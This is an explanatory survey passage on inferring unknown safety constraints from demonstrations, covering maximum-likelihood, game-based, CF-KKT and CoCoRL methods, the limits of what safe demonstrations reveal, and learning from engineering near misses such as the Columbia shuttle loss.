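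The engineer has to know the reward because a traveller might prefer the upper bridge for its view. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as given. Anwar and colleagues defend this by arguing that the task is often easy to write down, but what to avoid while doing it is hard to specify. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that it is more realistic to treat people's preferences as a mixture of several unknown aims. A method that permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour doesn't need the reward, but it can do badly on any new task.

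### What a perfect agent's choices prove

If demonstrators always take the best permitted route, then any route that obeys the known rules and scores better on the task's objective must break an unknown rule. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this into an algorithm. It samples better-scoring routes for each demonstrated task, then searches for maps of forbidden cells in which every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every sampled route contains at least one forbidden cell.

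The smallest example is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle, in which agents take the shortest safe path from a start to a goal. Before any demonstration, each cell could be safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps. The table shows how many of these maps remain possible after demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Maps left, using demonstrated routes only | Maps left, using cheaper untaken routes as well |
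|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Demonstrated routes can only show which cells are allowed, so we need the routes the agent did not take to rule out a map with no obstacles. The last three maps differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. Every better route through one of these cells also passes through the other, so no further demonstration can show which map is correct.

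A long route that the demonstrator avoided is weak evidence about any particular cell on it, because one forbidden cell is enough to rule out the whole route. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch. If the new route differs at a single cell and is better by the demonstrator's objective, that cell must be forbidden. But the method can prove only the outer layer of an obstacle forbidden, because any route into the interior also crosses that layer.

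People are not perfect, so they may miss a safe route with a slightly lower cost than their own. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the cost of the driver's route. Between 90% and 100%, they assumed that the probability of the route being unsafe fell steadily from one to zero.

### The maximum-likelihood method

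Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit model of how agents err. An agent may take any open route, but the probability falls exponentially with the cost:

P(route) = exp(−cost) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all open routes. Forbidding a route removes its term from Z, which makes every remaining route more probable.

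Suppose that three roads lead to a town. The direct road costs 4, and detours to the north and south cost 6 each.

| Road | Cost | exp(−cost) | Share of travellers, all roads open | Share of travellers, direct road forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 0.0183 | 78.7% | 0% |
| Northern detour | 6 | 0.0025 | 10.7% | 50% |
| Southern detour | 6 | 0.0025 | 10.7% | 50% |

With all roads open, about 21% of travellers take a detour, so the probability that ten in a row do so is 0.213¹⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. If the direct road is forbidden, all ten are certain to take a detour. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5 million in favour of the constraint, with each traveller contributing a factor of 4.7. Although nobody in this record came to harm or even tried the direct road, someone who had put the odds at a million to one against a constraint should now put them at about five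 to one in favour.

The evidence is weaker when the travellers are less competent. The full model multiplies the cost by a parameter β, which was 1 in the calculation above. With β = 0.1, travellers care much less about cost, and 62% of them take a detour even when all the roads are open. Ten detours in a row then have a probability of about 0.9%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 5 million to about 120.

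To find the most likely constraint, Scobee and Sastry choose the one that forbids the routes with the highest total probability in an unconstrained world, without forbidding any demonstrated route. If nothing limited the choice of constraint, this rule would forbid every route that nobody took. If all ten travellers happened to go north, closing the southern road as well would make their record another 1,024 times more probable, even if that road were safe.

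Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. They add these one at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They measure the improvement as the natural logarithm of the factor by which a constraint raises the probability of each demonstration, and use a threshold of 0.1 in their main examples. They prove that this search removes at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same number of constraints would remove.

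In the road example, closing the direct road improves the fit by 1.55. If everyone went north, closing the southern road would improve it by a further 0.69, so the algorithm would close it too. Three travellers choosing between equally good detours would all pick the same side 25% of the time, but ten would do so only 0.2% of the time. In Scobee and Sastry's experiments, false alarms also became rarer with more demonstrations.

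The method can also miss a real hazard. Suppose a fourth road costs 12. Once the direct road is closed, only about 1 traveller in 800 would choose the fourth, so closing it improves the fit by 0.001 and the algorithm leaves it open, however deadly it is. In Scobee and Sastry's test on a 9-by-9 grid, agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for that goal would rarely have moved that way even without the ban.

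The researchers also tried the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle, and the researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. They learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, which directly showed where people would walk if nothing were in the way. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but those were enough to make the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were clear.

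Every demonstration has to respect the constraint. If one reckless traveller takes the direct road and arrives safely, the algorithm can no longer forbid that road, even if every other traveller avoided it. Someone therefore has to remove reckless demonstrations beforehand, which is difficult if nobody yet knows what counts as reckless.

### A game between a learner and a classifier

Checking candidate constraints one by one is impractical for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that scores every state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training raises the scores along the experts' routes and lowers them along the routes a simulated agent takes under the current constraint. It also penalizes low scores to reduce unnecessary prohibitions.

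Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat this alternation as a game between two algorithms. A learner finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. A classifier then chooses a new constraint c to make the following difference as large as possible:

J(learner, c) − J(expert, c)

where J is the expected total of c over one run. In practice, Kim and colleagues train a network to output 1 on states that the learner visited and −1 on states that the experts visited. In the first round there may be no useful constraint yet, so the learner goes straight through the obstacle and the classifier marks the places where no expert went. The learner then finds the most rewarding route around the marked region, and the classifier marks any part of that route that the experts also avoided. The rounds continue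 until the learner's behaviour is hard to tell from the experts'.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints produces a policy that gets as much reward as the experts and is almost as safe under the true constraint. That constraint may still be wrong, because two constraints that differ only in states the experts never visit can fit the demonstrations equally well.

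Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with a limit on either its speed or its position. After ten rounds the learned limits were nearly exact, with errors of 0.006 for speed and less than 0.001 for position. An adaptation of the method by Chou and colleagues, which estimates the constraint once instead of in rounds, had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. Restricting the classifier to a straight boundary in the relevant quantity made the task easier. When Kim and colleagues added noise to the experts' actions, the game no longer recovered the exact limits, but the resulting policy still got more reward than the noisy experts and was just as safe.

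### Why several tasks help

With demonstrations of only one task, the classifier tends to forbid too much. Learners usually act somewhat randomly, so over many runs they visit almost every state they can reach. The classifier can most easily separate them from the experts by forbidding everything the experts didn't do. For example, if a robot learns only from someone making toast, the classifier might forbid it from using the sink.

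A person washing up wants to clear the sink, and a person doing another task with the same plates has a different goal, but both would avoid breaking plates even when a rougher movement would be quicker. Kim and colleagues use this overlap by training one classifier on the demonstrations from all the tasks, with a separate learner for each task. If experts avoid a place in one task only because it is out of their way, it will probably lie on a useful route in another. If they avoid it in every task, even when it would be a shortcut, a shared constraint explains their behavior much better.

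The main test used a maze with walls that the robot could pass through for a penalty. The ten tasks had different goals, and the learner had to infer the walls from experts who went around them. A classifier trained on a single task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten classifiers separately and then averaging their outputs or taking the highest value also failed. A single classifier trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls.

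Identifying an arbitrary constraint exactly would take far more tasks. Kim and colleagues show that it can be done with one distinct expert policy for each combination of state and action, provided that every expert could earn a higher reward without the constraint. A 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves would need 400 policies. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker result, that a constraint learned from enough demonstrated tasks will work well on average on new tasks from the same distribution. It can still work badly on an unusual task.

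An engineer who can choose which tasks are demonstrated may need fewer demonstrations. A demonstration is most informative where it touches the constraint's boundary, as when a driver cuts a corner as closely as possible. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) therefore finds where the boundary is most uncertain and picks a start and a goal that should make the best route touch it there. In simulations and on a real robot arm, it recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

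### CF-KKT

A learner in these games has to try routes that may be forbidden. This is harmless in a simulator, but many systems don't have an accurate one, and trying the routes in reality could cause the accident that the constraint should prevent. Offline methods work from fixed recordings instead. The main earlier one, ICSDICE, needs recordings of other behaviour as well as the experts', and some of that behaviour may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced a method that infers the constraint from safe expert recordings alone. The method is called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test of whether a solution to a constrained problem is optimal.

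Zhang and colleagues first learn the dynamics by training a neural network on the experts' recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its predictions are most accurate close to what the experts did, where there is data.

A second network represents the constraint c, and the optimality conditions provide part of its training. Imagine a walker who gains by going east but stops at a certain point. The reward still pulls eastward, so if stopping there is optimal, a constraint must be pushing back with equal force. If the reward exerts no pull where the walker stops, there is no sign of a constraint. The conditions express this with a multiplier λ for the strength of the push:

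c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ × c = 0, and the slope of (−r + λc + a term for the dynamics) is 0

The condition λ × c = 0 means that the constraint affects an agent only when the agent is at the constraint's boundary. Training penalises the network when the experts' recordings violate these conditions under its current estimate of c. The exact conditions link each step of a recording to the next, but training with them was numerically unstable or ruined the robots' performance. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an approximation that checks each step separately.

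The experts' recordings contain little information about states the experts never entered, so CF-KKT generates alternatives to what the experts did. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a recording, makes 64 copies with random changes to the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict where each copy would lead. Each alternative's score is its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward an agent could still collect afterwards. Without that estimate, a car could score well by speeding into a dead end. CF-KKT keeps the alternatives that score higher than the expert's own actions and trains the network to give each one a positive average value of c, which marks it as forbidden.

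The justification is a lemma about an idealised version of the method, in which the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. Let V*(x) be the most that an agent can earn from state x in the remaining time without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if it can't avoid breaking it. The score of an alternative with H steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴV*(x_H)

where the r terms are the rewards at successive steps, x_H is the final state and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The lemma states that any alternative with a higher score than the expert's must break the constraint at one or more of its H steps.

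The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an alternative scores higher and none of its steps breaks the constraint. It must have some permitted continuation, because otherwise its score would be minus infinity. Joining it to the best such continuation gives a complete route that obeys the constraint and earns more than the expert did from the same starting point. But the expert was optimal, so no such route can exist.

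Real experts are not perfectly optimal, and both the dynamics and the later rewards are estimates, so Zhang and colleagues checked the selected alternatives against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the alternatives broke the constraint somewhere, as the lemma predicts. The training also relies on most of the states within each alternative being forbidden, which the lemma doesn't guarantee, but in the tests 75% to 100% of them were. In one task, no alternative broke the constraint at its first step but 83% were violating it by the last, so a much shorter look-ahead would have missed the hazard.

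Neither part of the training worked well alone. When trained with only the imagined alternatives, the network ranked states by danger well but classified every test state as forbidden. With only the optimality conditions, it ranked states little better than chance in four of the five tasks and usually allowed too many. With both, it ranked states almost as well as with the alternatives alone and placed the boundary between allowed and forbidden states much more accurately.

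### How well CF-KKT performed

Researchers can score an inferred constraint only if they know the true one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so they add artificial constraints to simulated environments and train experts to respect them. Zhang and colleagues also use simulated experts and known constraints.

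Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE and with SMODICE, an imitation method that they modified to produce a constraint. In four two-dimensional mazes, they measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions, which is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, and scored highest in every maze. To put the methods on the same scale, they counted the 15% of positions with the highest danger scores as forbidden for each method. The overlap therefore measures whether a method ranks the right positions as most dangerous, but not whether it can determine how much to forbid.

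Better maps led to safer routes. In a zigzag maze, a planner using CF-KKT's map spent 9.3% of its time in the forbidden region, compared with 20.9% for ICSDICE's map, and reached the goal slightly more often. Even a planner using the true map spent 6% of its time there, because the simulated vehicle clipped corners.

The robot tasks were harder, with up to 27 numbers describing each state. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the robot broke the constraint.

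| Robot | Forbidden behaviour | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Moving forward too fast | 2.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Ant | Turning its joints too fast | 15.3 | 82.3 | 124.2 |
| Hopper | Bending its foot too far | 17.6 | 110.6 | 82.9 |
| Half-cheetah | Going back past a set point | 54.3 | 83.0 | 313.1 |
| Walker | Moving forward too fast | 74.3 | 170.1 | 37.6 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five tasks, but the results varied widely between the ten runs of each. For the half-cheetah, the gap of 29 violations is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so it could be due to chance. SMODICE had half as many violations as CF-KKT on the walker, but earned much less reward. CF-KKT earned less reward than ICSDICE in three of the tasks, including the ant with a speed limit, where CF-KKT averaged 1,130 and ICSDICE averaged 1,257. In some mazes, CF-KKT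 also had more violations than IQ-Learn, a method that imitates experts without inferring a constraint. But in the maze where IQ-Learn had almost no violations, it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

For the robot tasks, all the methods received 50,000 steps of expert behaviour. The competing methods also received 200,000 steps from worse policies, and between 23% and 74% of those steps broke the constraint, depending on the task. CF-KKT still inferred better constraints in most cases, from data that contained no violations. Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' final policies on the extra recordings, after using the inferred constraint to filter out steps that appeared unsafe. The violation counts therefore measure how well CF-KKT filters mixed data, not how safe a robot would be if it had learned only from careful experts.

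Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler case, in which only one number in the constraint is unknown. They used the optimality conditions, learned dynamics and a single expert recording for each task, without imagined alternatives. For the half-cheetah, which must not go back past −3.0, they estimated a limit of −2.98, compared with −1.23 for ICSDICE. For an ant with the same limit, they estimated −2.05, compared with −3.99 for ICSDICE. The two errors for the ant are almost the same size, but the first keeps the robot out of some safe ground, while the second lets it go almost a full unit into the forbidden region.

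CF-KKT still depends on knowing the reward, including how it changes with small changes in behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained only to predict its value, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well brought violations down to 51.1. But those slopes came from the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work when the experts' reward is unknown.

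## What constraint inference cannot recover

Constraint inference finds hazards from the detours that careful agents make, so it provides no evidence about places those agents had no reason to go. A detour can show how far the agents kept away, but not exactly what they were avoiding. The method also relies on assumptions about what the agents knew, what they wanted and what their vehicles could do, and an error in any of these can lead it to infer a false hazard or miss a real one.

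### Hazards that no reward leads to

Let m be the probability that an agent would pass through a certain place on one trip if nothing were wrong with it. If the place is forbidden, competent agents always avoid it. If it isn't, n independent agents all happen to avoid it with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio in favour of a constraint is therefore

1 / (1 − m)ⁿ

This uses the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, with m in place of the harm rate, so when m is small, reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 3/m demonstrations. In the earlier example of three roads to a town, 79% of travellers would take the direct road if it were open, so two detours are enough. With the direct road closed, reaching the same ratio for a fourth road would take about 2,400 travellers if that road costs 12, and about 7 million if it costs 20. The formula doesn't include how deadly the road is. Even if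 a mine shaft far from any footpath would kill everyone who stepped into it, walkers' routes would look the same as if the ground were solid.

Even when an obstacle is in the way, demonstrations can prove only its outer layer forbidden. Chou and colleagues showed that this layer is no thicker than the furthest an agent can move between recorded steps. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second and recorded ten times a second, that is 1.5 metres. More frequent recording makes the layer thinner, and if the route is recorded continuously, only the obstacle's edge can be proved forbidden. Even parts of the edge may be impossible to prove forbidden. For agents that minimise distance, a route along a straight wall is already as short as possible, so staying out of the wall is no evidence that it is forbidden.

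Kim and colleagues argue that engineers often don't need a complete map of the hazards, because a new agent will tend to visit only some of the possible states. That argument fails if a new task leads a robot across the ground with the mine shaft.

Existing experiments hardly test this case. In two of Zhang and colleagues' five robot tasks, the constraint limited forward speed, and the reward increased with forward speed. In all five, nearly all the better-scoring alternatives broke the constraint, so the good results are evidence only about hazards that an agent would run into by seeking more reward.

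### What the driver was avoiding

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a forest track too narrow for a car to steer around it. The failure set contains the states in which the disaster has already happened, here those in which the car has hit the tree. The backward reachable tube is larger and contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid the failure set. If the car can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A car travelling at that speed 15 metres from the tree is undamaged, but it is already in the tube because it cannot stop in time.

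Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that safe demonstrations cannot separate these two sets. Their lemma compares an expert who must stay out of the failure set F with one who must stay out of its tube, BRT(F). For any reward,

the best policies that avoid F = the best policies that avoid BRT(F)

A policy that never enters the failure set can't enter the tube either, because from the tube it would inevitably reach the failure set. Conversely, the failure set is part of the tube, so a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. Both rules therefore permit exactly the same policies and have the same best policy, so a driver who thinks only about the tree and a driver who thinks about stopping distances will leave the same recordings.

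The first step assumes that a crash is certain once the car is in the tube. Qadri and colleagues' formal definition of the tube also includes states from which the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, would force a crash. An expert could enter such a state in calm weather and come out safely.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised version of the game between a learner and a classifier, and shows that a single round recovers exactly the tube. The learner has no constraint yet and acts somewhat randomly, so it visits every state with some frequency. The expert also acts somewhat randomly but visits only the states outside the tube. The best classifier scores each state s by

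c(s) = log(learner's frequency of s / expert's frequency of s)

which is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. The result requires unlimited data and an expert who visits every safe state. Recordings of several tasks come closer to this, but safe states that no expert happened to visit still look just like the tube.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car in an open area with a round obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction about twice as much as a sluggish version, and a disturbance could push either sideways. The researchers trained experts who knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations for each version with varied starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm. They also computed each tube directly from the obstacle and the equations of motion.

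The constraints learned from the two versions of the car differed, although the obstacle was the same. Each constraint resembled the tube of the car that had produced the demonstrations, and the sluggish car's tube was larger. The evidence comes from one simple system and three training runs, and the learned regions had errors where the demonstrations were sparse. The researchers suggest that others had overlooked the difference between the tube and the failure set because they usually tested agile robots, whose tubes are only slightly larger than the failure set.

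Recovering the tube can be an advantage, because a safety system needs to intervene while a crash is still avoidable, and the tree's location alone doesn't show when that is. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. They then trained a filter that changes a controller's commands only when necessary to keep the system in the safe states. In four simulated systems, including a quadrotor, the filter outperformed two earlier methods and did about as well as one trained on the true labels.

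### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

The tube depends on the brakes as well as the tree, so a constraint learned from one vehicle can be wrong for another. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at rate b stops in a distance of v²/2b. Suppose an engineer learns the constraint from the car above, where b is 8, and uses it for automatic braking in a lorry, where b is 4. The lorry needs twice the car's stopping distance but starts braking only when the car would have to, so it hits the tree.

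| Speed (m/s) | Distance the car needs (m) | Distance the lorry needs (m) | Lorry's speed when it hits the tree (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 25 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 112.5 | 21.2 |

The constraint was correct in the car's recordings, but a lorry that follows it starts braking at half the distance it needs. At every speed, the lorry hits the tree at 71% of its original speed.

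The error disappears if the lorry's controller has a model of the lorry's brakes and plans to stay out of the car's tube at every future moment. The tube includes the tree, so at 20 metres per second the lorry has to start braking 50 metres from the tree. Applying the lorry's constraint to the car makes the car less efficient instead. At that speed, the car would have to stay at least 50 metres from the tree, although it could stop in 25.

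Qadri and colleagues expect no loss when a constraint is transferred from a perfectly agile vehicle to a less agile one, and too much caution when it is transferred from a less agile vehicle to a more agile one. They also expect too much caution when it is transferred from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one, but the lorry is a counterexample. If the old vehicle's tube lies entirely inside the new vehicle's, as they assume, then any policy that keeps the new vehicle out of its own tube also keeps it out of the old one, so the transferred constraint doesn't rule out any safe policy.

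Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the tree itself by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The failure set lies in every vehicle's tube, so the remaining states would still include it. They have not tested the idea, and the braking example shows a limit to it. The car's tube is inside the lorry's, so the states common to both are the car's tube, and the lorry's recordings add nothing. The vehicles would need to have different strengths, such as one that brakes hard and another that turns sharply.

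The related problem of inferring what an expert wants has a firmer result. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises recent proofs that demonstrations in one environment leave the reward ambiguous, but that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. The paper is about choosing which dynamics to show the expert, since demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect. These proofs are about rewards, so they don't establish that two vehicles are enough to separate a failure set from its tube.

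A constraint may also transfer better if it is expressed without reference to the vehicle. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, infer rules about the order of events, such as waiting until a traffic light turns green. A map of forbidden positions can't express such a rule, because the same position is allowed at one time and forbidden at another. Their algorithm searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and the learner's own attempts break, preferring short formulas. They learned a rule for keeping a peg in contact with a hole during insertion and transferred it to a real robot, with the hole tilted in a way the demonstrations had not included.

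### Experts who were wrong, lucky or misunderstood

Experts can't avoid a hazard that none of them knows about. Suppose a bridge collapses on 1 crossing in 10,000, and the experts cross it 1,000 times in total. There is a 90% chance that they never see it collapse. The zero-failure bound would then still allow a harm rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, but a method that treats every demonstrated state as permitted will mark the bridge as certainly safe. The demonstrations leave this method worse off than having no data on the bridge, because they make it rule out the correct answer.

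Selecting demonstrations by how they ended has the same effect, through survivorship bias. If 100 drivers overtake on a blind bend and 20 of them crash, an engineer who keeps only the safe runs has 80 recordings of overtaking and no sign of danger.

Experts can also share a mistaken belief that something is dangerous. When ten travellers independently avoided the direct road, the likelihood ratio in favour of a constraint was about 5 million. If all ten were following the same guide, who may have been repeating a rumour, they made only one independent choice, and the ratio is 4.7.

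Mistakes about the reward can produce equally confident errors. Suppose the travellers enjoy the view from the detours, so that each detour costs them 3 instead of 6. With every road open and safe, 84% of them would take a detour, and ten in a row would do so 18% of the time. A learner who doesn't know about the view would put the probability of ten detours in a row at 2 in 10 million and conclude that the direct road is almost certainly forbidden. Yang and Sibai describe the same problem in their method, which will learn that some safe states are forbidden if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety. A learner who instead underestimates how much the expert would gain from a shortcut will miss hazards, because the expert's decision to avoid it will look unremarkable.

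A learned reward can lead to more constraint violations than the true reward, even when its slope has been matched to the true one. For the ant with a limit on joint speed, Zhang and colleagues counted 67.0 violations per run with such a reward, compared with 15.3 with the true one.

Poorly optimised demonstrations cause a similar error. This may be why Zhang and colleagues estimated an ant's backward limit as −2.05 when it was really −3.0. The method requires every recorded position to be permitted, so the recorded ant can't have gone back further than −2.05. The algorithm therefore counted the unvisited stretch between −2.05 and −3.0 as forbidden.

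The learner also needs to know which routes the experts could have taken. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), competent people control a robot through an interface that restricts its movements, so they take inefficient routes to the goal. A learner that assumed they could move the robot freely would infer constraints that don't exist. The paper's method instead rewards the robot for progress towards the goal and lets it find shorter routes. This is appropriate if the experts couldn't take those routes, but not if they avoided them because of a danger, and the demonstrations alone look the same in both cases.

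Estimating the dynamics from data can introduce further errors. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics shifts the recovered limit by at most a roughly proportional amount, but the factor of proportionality depends on the problem and can be large. The guarantee covers only small errors, and a model trained on careful driving may be badly wrong about a skid.

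### CoCoRL

A more cautious approach permits only combinations of what the experts did, without trying to explain why they avoided anything. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The demonstrations must be safe but don't have to be optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know the experts' rewards.

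CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected totals for a list of features, such as time spent speeding. It assumes that every unknown constraint limits some weighted sum of these totals. If a driver tosses a coin before each trip to choose between two policies that respect such a limit, the expected totals are the average of the two policies' totals, so they also respect the limit. The same holds for any number of policies mixed in any proportions. The totals that mixtures of the demonstrated policies can reach form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. By the safety theorem, every policy whose totals lie in the hull satisfies all the constraints.

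For example, let the two features be minutes per trip spent speeding and minutes spent too close to the car in front. The true rule, hidden from the learner, is that their sum must not exceed 10. Three safe drivers have values of (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 6), so the hull is the triangle between those points. A new policy at (4, 3) is on the hull's edge, halfway between the second and third drivers, so CoCoRL permits it. A policy at (5, 4) is safe under the true rule, but CoCoRL forbids it because it is outside the hull. The hull has an area of 24 and the true safe region has an area of 50, so CoCoRL forbids more than half of the safe combinations.

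Lindner and colleagues also proved that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, there are constraints and rewards under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe. In the example, the recordings are consistent with a true limit that runs exactly along the line from (8, 0) to (0, 6).

The first tests of CoCoRL used 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies remained safe when the goals changed, and when the grid changed from one where 20% of actions were random to one with no randomness. Choosing the best of the demonstrated policies worked equally well until the randomness was removed, but then became unsafe.

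Three methods that represented the constraints as penalties in a reward function all produced unsafe policies, even the one that knew the experts' true rewards. A penalty large enough to deter a driver with little to gain from speeding may not deter one with more to gain. Lindner and colleagues proved that in some problems no single penalty can explain the behaviour of experts with different rewards. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found a trade-off between simpler inference and results that generalise to new environments.

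The second test used a simulated road junction. In one version, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was to go straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers were defensive during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the planner couldn't find a policy inside the hull, the car stood still before the junction and earned no reward.

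Transfer worked because CoCoRL limits feature totals rather than the positions of a particular car. But the features in this test included crashing and leaving the road, so the researchers had already identified the disasters. If a catastrophe depends on something the features leave out, such as ice, a policy can match the demonstrators' totals exactly and still be much more dangerous. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrators were safe. If they unknowingly ran a small risk, a mixture of their policies would carry that risk too.

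More demonstrations make mixtures of old behaviour less likely to perform poorly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues proved that the loss in performance eventually vanishes if the demonstrators are optimal and the new tasks resemble theirs. But the demonstrations have to reach the corners of the true safe region, which can number on the order of 100,000 with ten constraints on ten features. Until then, the agent needs something safe to do when no permitted policy fits the task. It can stop before a junction, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, so there it would do better to ask an adviser who knows the way.

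## Learning from near misses

Near misses stop short of disaster only by chance, as when two aircraft pass a few metres apart, or a seal on a rocket burns partly through in flight and an inspector finds the damage afterwards. Records of uneventful operation, or of people avoiding a hazard, don't show the hazard itself. A near miss shows part of it, and someone survives to describe what happened. But people overlook near misses, count them as successes or keep quiet about them, so a collection of near misses is also a selected sample.

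### What a partial failure adds

Most disasters take several steps, and a near miss completes some of them. The harm rate is then a product:

harm rate = chance of a partial failure × chance that a partial failure becomes a disaster

Suppose a chemical plant runs 10,000 batches, of which 40 overheat and none explodes. The chance of overheating is about 0.4%. The zero-failure bound, applied to the 40 overheated batches, gives at most about a 7% chance that an overheated batch explodes. Multiplying the two gives at most about 3 explosions in 10,000 batches, the same bound the plant would get without any record of overheating.

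So counting near misses doesn't tighten the bound, but it helps engineers decide what to test. They can overheat small batches on purpose in an armoured vessel and measure the second factor directly. If 1 in 200 explodes, and full-size batches behave the same way, the plant's harm rate is about 2 in 100,000. If 1 in 20 explodes, the rate is ten times higher, and the plant had only a 13% chance of seeing no explosions in its 40 overheated batches.

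The reason a batch didn't explode also matters. A relief valve that opened at its rated pressure will probably open again, but a technician who happened to walk past and turn off the heat may not be there next time. An operator may log both events as "overheating, no damage", although only the second outcome depended on luck.

Working backwards from disasters makes near misses look more predictive than they are. Engineers Ireland summarises research by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, who found several near misses before every failure they examined. Because they started from failures, their result can't show how often a near miss leads to a failure. For example, plants that never exploded may have overheated just as many batches as plants that did.

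### From event to dataset

A near miss becomes a data point only if someone notices it, recognises what it could have led to, dares to report it and files it where others will look.

Near misses are hard to notice because they leave no wreckage. In 2000, acceleration problems accounted for less than 10% of complaints about the Toyota Camry. Toyota introduced a new accelerator system in 2001, and by 2009, when a Toyota-made Lexus accelerated out of control and crashed fatally, the share was almost 50%. The Honda Accord's share typically stayed below 10%. One complaint about a surging car looks like driver error and stands out only in comparison with a baseline. The comparison shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause, since a trapped floor mat and an electronic fault can produce the same complaint.

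People can also see an event clearly and misjudge it. NASA designed the space shuttle's heat shield on the assumption that no debris would hit it. Footage showed debris hitting it on flight after flight, and inspectors found the damage. But the shuttles came home, so NASA classed the flights as successes and the damage as a maintenance issue. In 2003 a briefcase-sized piece of foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. NASA's anomaly reports for unmanned missions show that staff recognised and reported more near misses when their organisation emphasised safety and when the project's stakes were high.

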